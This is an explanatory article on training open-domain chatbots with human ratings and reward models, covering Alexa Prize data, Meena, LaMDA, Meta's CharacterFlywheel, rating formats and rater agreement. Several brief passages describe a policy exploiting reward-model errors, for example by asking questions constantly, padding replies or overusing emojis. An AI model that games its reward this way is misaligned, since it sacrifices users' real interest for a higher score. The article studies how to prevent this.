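# Using human ratings of coherence and engagement to train open-domain chatbots

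## Open-domain chatbots, human ratings and rewards

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject and has no set task to complete. A restaurant booking assistant succeeds when the customer has a table, but an open-domain chatbot has no such endpoint, so its developers need another way to judge its quality. Many use human ratings. People hold or read conversations with the chatbot and rate how coherent and interesting its replies are. The developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot until its replies receive higher predicted ratings. This method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI also used to make ChatGPT.

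### Why imitation produces dull replies

A chatbot's training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect many human exchanges and train the model to make the recorded replies as probable as possible given the messages before them, an objective called maximum likelihood. Suppose a hundred people each reply to a friend whose house has just been burgled. Eight say "Oh no, I'm so sorry," and the other 92 each say something different, such as asking about the dog or offering a spare room. A model that fits these data perfectly gives the stock phrase a probability of 8 percent and every other reply 1 percent. If the chatbot then picks the most probable reply, it produces the stock phrase every time, even though most people said something more specific. The same phrase also suits a lost job or a broken leg, so it recurs throughout the training data.

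Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, call this the generic response problem. They write that the "safe" replies are arguably correct but convey little, and lead to short conversations and dissatisfied users. Khayrallah (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, measured how common the fault was by checking whether a model scored "I don't know" better than the human reply it had trained on. Reasonable baseline models did so for most prompts. Tuning the training settings cut the share to below 5 percent, so models trained by imitation are prone to the fault but can largely avoid it. However, a model that prefers the human reply to "I don't know" can still be dull.

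Current language models show a related weakness. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew on 26,000 real user queries that have no single right answer, and found that a model tends to give similar responses repeatedly. It found a stronger effect across different models, which gave strikingly similar responses to one another. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output on some datasets is more varied than the text it should match.

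### Why there is no answer key

Scoring replies against a reference answer, as developers of translation software do, is a poor way to correct a dull chatbot because one message has many good replies. BLEU, a standard translation measure, counts the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human translation. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives an example about a break-in, where the recorded reply is "When was the break-in?" The replies "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt" are just as good, but the first shares only one word with the recorded reply and the second shares none. Scoring against a single reference can even favour generic replies, since their common words are likely to appear in any reference.

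Adding references helps only to a limited extent. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls it impractical to pick any finite set of correct responses for a given context. The difficulty also grows as the conversation continues. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Alexa Prize* that two pairs of people with similar backgrounds and knowledge may have completely different conversations. Human judgement therefore remains the standard, which requires deciding what the judges should look for.

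### Coherence and two kinds of engagement

Take an invented message: "I started rowing last week and my hands are covered in blisters." Here are three possible replies.

| Reply | Coherent? | Engaging? |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds painful. I hope it gets better." | Yes | No |
| "An octopus has three hearts, and one of them stops when it swims!" | No | Yes |
| "New rowers often grip the oar too hard. Are you in a crew, or out there on your own?" | Yes | Yes |

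Coherence is the degree to which a reply makes sense and fits what came before. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what the chatbot thinks about the Mars mission. They consider a reply about space exploration that offers no opinion weakly coherent.

Engagement has two meanings that are easily confused. Rated engagement is a person's judgement that a reply or conversation is interesting or worth continuing. Behavioural engagement is what users do, such as how long they talk, whether they come back and which reactions they leave. The two can differ. Venkatesh and colleagues used the number of turns (a turn is one message by one party) and the length of the conversation as signs of engagement, but acknowledged that a conversation can also run long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the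 user. They checked a random sample and judged this effect negligible in their data.

Real chatbot replies, like invented examples, can be coherent without being interesting. Yi and colleagues had annotators judge chatbot replies one at a time, and the annotators rated 80 percent of them comprehensible, 45 percent on topic and only 16 percent interesting.

### The Alexa Prize

Those replies came from the Alexa Prize, a 2.5-million-dollar university competition that Amazon announced in September 2016. Teams built "socialbots", chatbots for spoken small talk and current events, and Amazon opened them to the public on 8 May 2017. A user who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of fifteen socialbots at random, without learning which. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) explains that the user could leave at any time and was then asked to give one to five stars in answer to the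 question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Many users preferred to answer with fractions such as "three and a half", so Amazon changed the system to accept them.

The competition gave researchers hundreds of thousands of ratings from the people who had held the conversations, covering more than 40,000 hours of talk in the first year. These ratings were rough measurements. Rating was optional, as *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) notes, so the ratings describe only the users who chose to give one. Venkatesh and colleagues report a very large standard deviation of 1.5 on the five-point scale. The average conversation had twelve turns, and a single rating at the end cannot show which turns pleased or annoyed the user. Users rated their willingness to talk again, which mixes coherence and interest with whatever else they cared about. When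 Amazon recruited more than 2,000 users to rate their conversations specifically for engagement, the average was 2.4, compared with 3 for Alexa users in general.

Amazon's target was a coherent and engaging conversation of 20 minutes with an average rating of at least 4. In the third competition, which ran from 2019 to 2020, the best seven-day average was 3.71, according to Gabriel, Liu and colleagues in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. *Advancing open domain dialog* reports a best seven-day average of 3.50 in the fifth, when large language models had become a main theme. Users and their expectations had probably changed between the two competitions, so it is hard to tell from the star ratings whether the chatbots got better or worse.

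Some teams trained chatbots directly on the feedback. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, in which many small models each proposed a reply. The system learned which reply to choose through reinforcement learning on crowdsourced labels and real conversations.

### From a rating to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. The program's rule for choosing actions is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the policy is the chatbot itself.

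A video game produces a score automatically, but in conversation a person would have to supply it, and training needs far more scores than people can give. A reward model learns from human judgements and then predicts a score for any new reply. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to continue stories in a chosen style. They had 5,000 human comparisons for each style and ran two million training episodes.

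The predictions contain errors, and a policy that pursues the predicted score alone may find them. If raters happened to like replies that ended in a question, the reward model might learn to score question marks, and the chatbot would end up interrogating everybody. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's replies move away from those of a reference model, often the chatbot as it stood after imitation. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) The whole objective is

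$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is a conversation so far, drawn from a collection *D*, *y* is a reply that the policy π generates for it, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that reply. 𝔼 means the average over these conversations and replies. The fraction is the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model π_ref, and the average of its logarithm is the KL divergence. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the reply's score by 0.46.

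The choice of β affects how dull the chatbot's replies are. In the exact solution to this objective, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives "Oh no, I'm so sorry" fifty times the probability of a good, specific reply. The specific reply becomes more likely only if its reward is higher by more than β ln 50, or about 3.9β. Ziegler and colleagues scale rewards so that those for the reference model's replies have a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the specific reply's reward must be more than 3.9 standard deviations higher when β is 1, but only 0.39 when β is 0.1. A high β therefore preserves stock phrases and other habits learned by imitation, while a low β lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

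Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in the story experiment, where people judged only the style. A chatbot's coherence can likewise come from ratings, from staying close to a model that already writes sensibly, or from both.

### The procedure from question to test

The full procedure has five steps, and the work of Yi and colleagues is an early example of all of them.

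1. Ask. The developers choose what raters will judge. Yi and colleagues found that direct judgements of coherence and engagement took too long, so they put four yes-or-no questions: whether the reply was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether the rater wanted to continue.
2. Label. Crowdworkers answered the questions for about 160,000 turns from more than 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations.
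3. Model. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the four answers from the reply and its context.
4. Train. They fine-tuned a chatbot to raise the predicted scores while it went on imitating recorded replies, which anchored it much as a KL penalty would. Separately, they built a reranker that used the predictions to choose among fifteen candidate replies.
5. Test. Four annotators rated 250 interactions from 1 to 5.

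Fine-tuning and reranking together raised mean coherence from 2.34 to 2.55 and mean engagement from 1.80 to 2.31. Fine-tuning alone raised them only to 2.36 and 1.87, so most of the gain came from the reranker. The reranker was trained to favour candidates whose wording was close to the recorded reply, and it used the human judgements only as inputs. The result is therefore weaker evidence for training on ratings than it first appears.

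Each step between a person's opinion of a conversation and what the chatbot learns is an approximation. The question captures part of what the person values. The answer depends on who gives it. When choosing among four texts, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The labels may also favour dull replies. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) describes nearly 200,000 crowdsourced labels for replies to Alexa users, which the researchers corrected by lowering the scores of generic responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour responses that a base model was already likely to produce, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that predicted such annotators' ratings perfectly would still push a chatbot towards conventional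 replies.

The reward model then adds its own errors. Yi and colleagues' predictions correlated at only 0.2 to 0.4 with people's ratings of the same replies. Training usually simplifies the conversation too. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, an episode ends after one reply, so the policy learns nothing from what the user would have said next. Finally, Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels trained it, because high ratings may only mean that the model has learned those people's quirks.

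By 2026 RLHF had become one of several stages of training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program cannot check social conversation this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, relying mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and secondarily on predictions of user behaviour. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised behavioural engagement in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the new version or the old one.

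## Choosing what raters judge and how they answer

Developers have to turn coherence and engagement into questions that a stranger can answer quickly. The most direct approach, asking about both in one question, works badly. To check their predictions, Yi and colleagues asked annotators to score each reply from 1 to 5 for how "coherent and engaging" it was. A rater might give a 3 to a reply that is sensible but dull or to one that is fascinating but off topic, so developers can't tell from the score alone which fault to fix.

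### Turning a quality into a question

In 2018, Venkatesh and colleagues at Amazon measured coherence by having annotators mark replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. They divided the number of these replies by the total number of utterances to get a response error rate. Chatbots with higher error rates received lower star ratings from users, with a correlation of −0.88. However, a chatbot can keep its error rate low by giving uninformative replies such as "I don't know", which are seldom incorrect or inappropriate.

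In 2019, Yi and colleagues used a broader set of four yes-or-no questions. Annotators answered them for each reply after reading the conversation up to that point.

| Question | What earns a yes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply comprehensible? | It makes sense after the user's message and is grammatical | Contradictions of something said earlier |
| Is it on topic? | It shares the message's topic or is relevant to it | Whether it answers the user |
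| Is it interesting? | It contains new and relevant information | Jokes, sympathy and good questions |
| Do I want to continue the conversation? | There is a natural way to go on | Whether anyone would want to |

Yi and colleagues used the answers on comprehensibility and topic as a proxy for coherence, and those on interest and continuing as a proxy for engagement. Annotators said yes to continuing for 71 percent of replies but called only 16 percent interesting, so at least 55 percent got a yes on continuing but not on interest. Part of the explanation is that, although the question about continuing used the words "I want", annotators were instructed to look for a natural way to go on, such as a question from the chatbot about the current subject.

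*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's researchers addressed dull replies more directly, by having raters answer two questions about their chatbot Meena's replies. Raters first judged whether a reply was sensible, and answered no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it was sensible, they then judged whether it was specific to the context. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

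To show why the second question was needed, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39 percent of DialoGPT's. The researchers had tried other questions in pilot studies, but these added no information, and raters agreed less on the more subjective ones.

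A specific reply can still be boring. In *LaMDA*, which describes Google's next chatbot, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) imagine a user asking how to throw a ball. "Pick it up and then throw it" is sensible and specific, but a description of how to hold the ball and swing the arm is more satisfying. They therefore added a third question, on interestingness. Raters said yes if a reply was likely to "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity", or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Unlike Yi and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require new information, so a joke can meet it.

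Five people labelled each LaMDA reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three said yes. A reply that was not sensible automatically counted as not specific, and one that was not specific counted as not interesting. So a fascinating remark about octopuses, made in reply to a rower talking about blisters, fails all three questions. The rule saves raters' time and prevents developers from rewarding random trivia. But a "not interesting" label can mean either that the reply was boring or that it made no sense, so a model trained on that label alone would partly learn to detect nonsense.

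Thoppilan and colleagues also kept interestingness separate from the chatbot's ability to prolong the conversation. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to do so. People who chatted with several language models rated TextDavinci best for sense, interest and overall quality, but they were about as inclined to continue talking with Davinci, whose replies were the most specific to what they had said. Developers who want to know whether people would continue a conversation therefore need to ask that separately.

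### The user or an outside reader

Yi and colleagues asked annotators whether they wanted to continue conversations that other people had held. Outside readers like these can rate any stored conversation, and several can rate the same one, but they may not react as the user did.

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) compared participants' ratings of four chatbots with outside readers' ratings, using 1,920 conversations. Paid participants acted out an emotional situation, chatted about it and rated the chatbot. Three outside readers then rated each conversation. For single conversations, the readers' scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' scores. For whole chatbots, the correlation was 0.97, but the rank correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Participants' ratings also differed between happy and unhappy situations, while the readers' ratings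 showed no significant difference.

Outside readers may therefore be good enough to identify a chatbot that is clearly better or worse than the rest. Training needs more accurate ratings because a reward model learns from labels on individual replies or conversations, and the match was poor at that level.

Users and outside readers can still disagree about conversations with newer chatbots. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In one, a user described an upcoming move, and the chatbot called it exciting and asked how the user felt. The user gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while three outside readers gave it an average of 3.67. Users also preferred chatbots that they felt shared their style of speaking, but outside readers' judgements of that similarity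 had no clear relationship with the users' own.

In the conversations about factual topics, users' preference correlated more strongly with how engaging they found the chatbot (0.80) than with how consistent they found it (0.50). This does not show that consistency matters less, because users rated consistency 4.57 out of 5 on average, and ratings that hardly vary cannot explain much of the variation in preference.

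People who took no part in a conversation may be better placed to answer some questions about it. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared ratings from students who had chatted with four chatbots against those of outside students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. Of these groups, the outside students and the crowdworkers agreed most closely on how the chatbots compared in consistency. The researchers suggest that outsiders judge such objective qualities with less emotion. This agreement doesn't prove that the ratings were right, but outside raters can at least see a contradiction in the transcript, while they may not be able to tell that the user was bored.

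The developers found larger differences between chatbots than anyone else did, so their ratings are a poor substitute for the public's. The researchers could recruit only eight outside students to read conversations, compared with 46 who were willing to chat, probably because talking to a chatbot is more fun than reading someone else's conversation with one.

### One reply or the whole conversation

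If raters label each reply, developers can see where a conversation went wrong and get many labels from one conversation. But this method can miss faults that build up slowly. For example, a chatbot that mentions its love of hiking nine times is repetitive, although each mention might seem fine on its own.

Averaging the labels for each turn can hide a single disastrous reply. An appendix to *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues that a conversation with a critical error cannot be good, so its lowest-scoring turn represents it better than the average does. When the researchers scored conversations this way, most received a 2, which would make them hard to tell apart.

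Raters can instead judge the conversation as a whole, but they may not weigh its parts equally. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers label each reply during a chat and then score the chatbot from 1 to 5. Labels on later replies were more closely related to the final score. The researchers suspect that the workers remembered recent replies best. Early replies are also mostly greetings, which give raters little to judge.

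Asking raters about many qualities at the end of a conversation may not add much information. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and Mohammadi, 2026) studied outside ratings of transcripts from chatbots that recommend products or media. The ratings for many of the qualities reflected one general impression, so a reader who liked a conversation rated it highly on all of them. This pattern is called the halo effect.

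### A scale, a yes-or-no answer or a comparison

A scale records how good something is, but raters use scales differently, and the raters themselves change over time. Smith and colleagues found that both their 1-to-5 scores and their yes-or-no labels depended heavily on the day they collected them, so they had to test all their chatbots at the same time to make the scores comparable.

A comparison avoids much of this trouble because the same person judges both chatbots at once. It can also reveal differences that a scale hides. Venkatesh and colleagues report that in Amazon's user studies, people who gave several chatbots the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. But a reply that wins a comparison may still be poor.

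Smith and colleagues tested which formats best separated two chatbots. They compared BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three closely related chatbots. The table gives its win rate, the share of comparisons it won, when the question was which chatbot the rater preferred. For the two formats in which raters saw one chatbot at a time, the researchers drew random samples of ratings and calculated how often BlenderBot 3B would score higher.

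| BlenderBot 3B compared with | Choice between two replies at each turn | Choice between two whole conversations | Yes or no for each reply | Score from 1 to 5 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A model with 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A model of the same size without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

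The model without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who are chatting notice such a reply at once when a better one is next to it, while readers of a finished conversation may overlook it. The 93 percent is also partly a result of the counting method, since it is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot 3B won more turns. It won 82 percent of the individual choices.

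Comparisons also worked best when the models differed only in the length of their replies, perhaps because raters could see both lengths at once. Raters may choose longer replies because they contain more, which is a real improvement, or because they look more impressive, in which case a reward model trained on the choices will learn to favour padding. The test treated BlenderBot 3B as the better chatbot throughout, so a high win rate shows that a format separates two chatbots, but not that it does so for a good reason.

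When the models differed in size, the formats performed more similarly, and those that covered the whole conversation did slightly better than their per-turn equivalents. No format was best in all three comparisons, and three pairs of closely related models are too few to support a general rule.

A later test favoured yes-or-no questions about particular behaviours. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots. Outside readers rated each conversation on a scale, rated each reply on a scale, compared pairs of conversations, and answered sixteen yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself, ignored the user or asked a follow-up question. The readers first practised on three conversations with known answers.

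With 32 conversations per chatbot, labels for self-contradiction showed a statistically significant difference in five of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots. Judgements of how engaging the chatbots were showed one in three pairs when raters scored each reply, two when they scored the whole conversation and one when they made a comparison. Readers generally agreed more on the behaviour labels, and taken together these labels also best explained the ratings given by the people who had chatted. But labelling took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, compared with less than three for rating the whole conversation on a scale.

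This result is evidence against comparing long conversations, which may be about different things. Finch and colleagues could not test comparisons of two replies to the same message, because they used conversations that had already taken place, so the result is not evidence against that format. None of their sixteen labels covers whether a reply is interesting, so the labels cannot replace a question about engagement. A chatbot's use of knowledge was a poor predictor of how highly people rated the conversation, while empathy, relevance and consistency predicted it much better. Yi and colleagues defined an interesting reply by its new information, so they may have been measuring something that users cared little about.

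### A finished transcript or a live chat

Finished conversations let developers test every chatbot on the same messages and reuse them later. Adiwardana and colleagues assembled 1,477 contexts of at most three turns for this purpose. They acknowledged that the results depended on how they had chosen the contexts, so they also had people chat freely with each chatbot for at least 14 turns, labelling its replies as they went.

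Meta uses both methods in CharacterFlywheel, the process it used to train 15 versions of its social chat models from January 2024 into 2025. The models play characters that users create and share. Nie and colleagues describe two kinds of annotation. In static annotation, trained annotators read a conversation from internal testing or public use and judge the final reply. In interactive annotation, they talk to a character themselves and judge each of its replies. In both kinds, they see the character's description and the conversation so far.

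Annotators mainly rank two alternative replies by how engaging they are. Each ranking gives a preference pair, which is two replies to the same context with the better one labelled. Annotators may also rewrite poor replies and answer questions about quality. Meta changed these questions as it added features and noticed new faults, but it always asked whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it was templated. A false refusal turns down a harmless request, and a templated reply repeats a pattern found across many replies or conversations. An annotator who sees only one conversation may miss such a pattern, and Meta also used automatic rules to find them.

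In a separate kind of live session, annotators mildly challenge the chatbot to see whether it stays in character. They tag replies that are inconsistent with the character's description and write a new reply if both alternatives fail.

Meta also filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis. Otherwise, if annotators usually preferred the longer reply, a reward model could predict their choices fairly well by counting words, and the chatbot would learn to ramble. The filter can remove useful comparisons, since a longer reply is sometimes better because it says more. It did not stop emoji use from rising sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Meta responded by changing its annotation guidelines and training data.

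Labels from interactive annotation were harder to learn from. Meta's final reward model correctly predicted 75 percent of the static preferences but only 65 percent of the interactive ones. In live comparisons, researchers must also choose which reply continues the conversation. Smith and colleagues used the one the rater preferred. When Meta compares two versions of its model, it picks one of the replies at random so that the conversation does not gradually come to suit the winning version.

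### A short rating form

A team could combine these methods in a form with five questions. The combination is untested.

1. "Which reply makes you more interested in carrying on?" The person chatting chooses between two replies at each turn, or answers "no difference". Engagement is that person's own reaction, which outside readers judge poorly, and a comparison avoids scores that drift from day to day. The team should discard pairs that differ greatly in length or emojis, and continue from a reply chosen at random.
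2. "How much would you like to talk to this chatbot again?" The same person answers from 1 to 5 at the end. This catches repetition and other faults that build up over a conversation. Because the answer covers the whole chat, one chatbot must supply all the replies, so the team needs separate chats without the comparisons in question 1. It should test all versions on the same days.
3. "Does this reply make sense, given everything said so far?" An outside reader answers yes or no for each reply. The instructions should count contradictions and factual errors as a no, which closes the gap in Yi and colleagues' question about comprehensibility.
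4. "Does it respond to this message in particular?" The reader answers only if the reply made sense, and says no if it would fit many other conversations. Without this question, a chatbot like GenericBot would score well.
5. "Does it refuse a harmless request?" A refusal can make sense and respond to the message in particular, so the reader needs a separate question to catch it. The team can leave stock phrases to software, which can count them across thousands of conversations.

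## How reliable the ratings are and what they cost

A team needs to know how much the answers to its rating questions depend on who gives them. The usual check is to show two raters the same replies and count how often they agree. This count can be misleading, because raters who answer at random will still agree most of the time if both nearly always answer no.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on most replies and still disagree about which ones are interesting. Suppose they read the same 100 replies and each calls 16 of them interesting, the same share as Yi and colleagues' annotators did. If they agree on 80 replies, both said no to 74 and yes to only 6, so the second rater rejected 10 of the 16 replies that the first found interesting.

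Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their number of yeses but assigned them to replies at random. In the example, both would say yes to 0.16 × 0.16, or about 3 percent of replies, and no to 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 73 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.26. If each rater had called half the replies interesting, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and 80 percent observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

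Yi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for the 1-to-5 ratings in their final test, which they call moderate agreement. This is hard to compare with the 0.26 above because they do not say whether they used ordinary or weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings. They also do not say how they applied a measure designed for two raters to their four annotators.

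Narrower rating tasks can raise agreement. Finch and colleagues developed ABC-Eval, a set of sixteen yes-or-no questions about behaviour, over several pilots. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. In the first pilot, each task asked about four to nine behaviours, and alpha was 0.18. The annotators complained that they had too many behaviours to keep in mind. The researchers then split the work into tasks covering one to four behaviours, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second group had a larger share of graduate students, but alpha also rose among graduate students alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots used only a handful of conversations.

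The final version also depended on selecting raters carefully. Workers who mislabelled three or more turns in the last practice conversation (two or more for the easiest tasks) could not continue. Most workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, failed, and too few students took part. Only workers from the annotation company SurgeHQ finished a trial batch within two weeks. Some of the high agreement on behaviour labels may therefore come from the selection and practice rather than from the questions.

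### Random error, taste and bias

Raters disagree for different reasons, and collecting more labels helps with only some of them.

Random error is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the conversation again, for example because they misread a reply or hesitated between a 3 and a 4. Taste is stable, so a rater who enjoys jokes and one who finds them tiresome will both feel the same next week. Bias pushes ratings in one direction for reasons unrelated to the quality the developers want to measure.

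Averaging ratings reduces random error, but it reduces the effect of individual taste only if the ratings come from different people. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 points for random error and 0.8 for taste. A single rating has a combined error of 1 point, because the squares of the two add up to 1. Averaging ratings from 25 people cuts the error to 0.2. If one person could rate the same conversation independently 25 times, the error would still be about 0.8, because that person's taste would affect every rating.

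A team that hires a few people to label thousands of replies is closer to the second case. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated comparisons of AI models with and without raters' consistent habits. Including these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

Even with enough raters, an average rating hides differences in taste. A chatbot that half the raters love and half dislike can have the same mean rating as one they all find passable.

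Collecting more ratings does not remove bias. Suppose half of a chatbot's users would give it a 5 and half a 2, so the true average is 3.5. If 40 percent of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 10 percent of the dissatisfied users do, the average rating is 4.4. With ten times as many users, the average would still be 4.4, but the developers would be more confident that it was right.

Mood also biases ratings, since participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's study rated chatbots differently after happy and unhappy situations. If people mostly remember the last few turns, the end of the conversation biases their ratings too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment that presented language models differently to different participants. The participants' ratings reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

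If a bias affects two chatbots equally, it cancels out when developers compare them. A bias is more likely to be equal if developers assign users at random and test both chatbots on the same days. But random assignment cannot remove a bias that a chatbot causes. If one chatbot bores people so much that they leave without rating it, the remaining ratings will make it look better than it is.

### How noisy users' star ratings are

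The Alexa Prize ratings contain all three kinds of error. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with Gunrock, which won the 2018 competition. Users gave 44 percent of the conversations a 5 and 11 percent a 1, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4.

An expert rated 50 randomly chosen five-star conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. In one five-star conversation from the dataset, the chatbot repeatedly failed to recognise the Harry Potter films, and the user ended by telling it to stop.

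Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make them more likely to come back if they were the user. They agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.83), but their choices often contradicted the users' star ratings.

| Difference between the two users' ratings | Pairs in which the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
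| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point difference between two users' ratings therefore predicted the experts' choice little better than chance. The users weren't necessarily wrong. The two ratings in each pair came from different people, so they reflect differences in taste as well as in the conversations. The experts had not taken part in the conversations, and outside readers are often poor judges of how a user felt. Their high kappa may partly reflect shared training, as the leading expert had spent over a year on an Alexa Prize team. The conversations also came from one chatbot and covered one subject, so many of the real differences between them were probably small.

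Liang and colleagues then tried to clean the ratings. A language model trained on the raw star ratings chose the same conversation as the experts in 73 percent of test pairs. The researchers next trained the model to tell real conversations from ones with a swapped message. They used the resulting model to find the 50 conversations most similar to each one and replaced its rating with their average, which raised agreement with the experts to 84 percent. Finally, they used 200 of the expert-judged pairs to find and remove ratings that made the predictions worse, which raised agreement to 89 percent.

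The averaging step works because random errors in 50 ratings largely cancel out. The removal step is riskier because it deletes ratings that conflict with the experts' choices. If users enjoy something that experts dislike, this step may delete the ratings that show it.

### Three annotators for every pair

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested whether it is worth paying several people to label the same replies. They had three annotators judge each of a set of preference pairs from user traffic, then made three training sets: one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, one with every label, including contradictory ones, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair.

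On each set, they trained a pointwise reward model, which scores each reply separately, and a pairwise reward model, which takes both replies as input together. The table shows how often each model chose the same reply as the annotators.

| Training labels | Pointwise, tested on single labels | Pointwise, tested on unanimous pairs | Pairwise, tested on single labels | Pairwise, tested on unanimous pairs |
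|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

When Meta tested the pointwise models on unanimous pairs, training improved them by about four points. On single labels, the gain was much smaller, with a best result of 60.2 percent against 59.0 for the baseline. Training on one random label per pair worked about as well as training on unanimous pairs and needed a third of the annotation.

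Noise does little harm in training, but only if the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to features of the replies, such as their length. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which one reply asks a good follow-up question and the other does not. Most people prefer the question, but each annotator picks it only 75 percent of the time. About 750 labels then favour the question and 250 go against it. The model still learns that questions are better, though less confidently than it would from perfect labels.

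In testing, each wrong label counts as a mistake by the model. If each annotator picks the majority's choice 75 percent of the time, a perfect model, which always picks it, scores only 75 percent on single labels. More generally, a model that picks the majority's choice in a fraction *a* of pairs has an expected score of

$$0.75a+0.25(1-a)=0.25+0.5a$$

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 80 percent of the time scores 65 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 70. The noise halves the measured improvement and limits the highest possible score to 75 percent. More test pairs make the score more precise but do not raise that limit. Meta's final reward model correctly predicted 65 percent of live preferences, but without knowing how often the annotators agree, it is unclear whether that is poor or close to the best possible.

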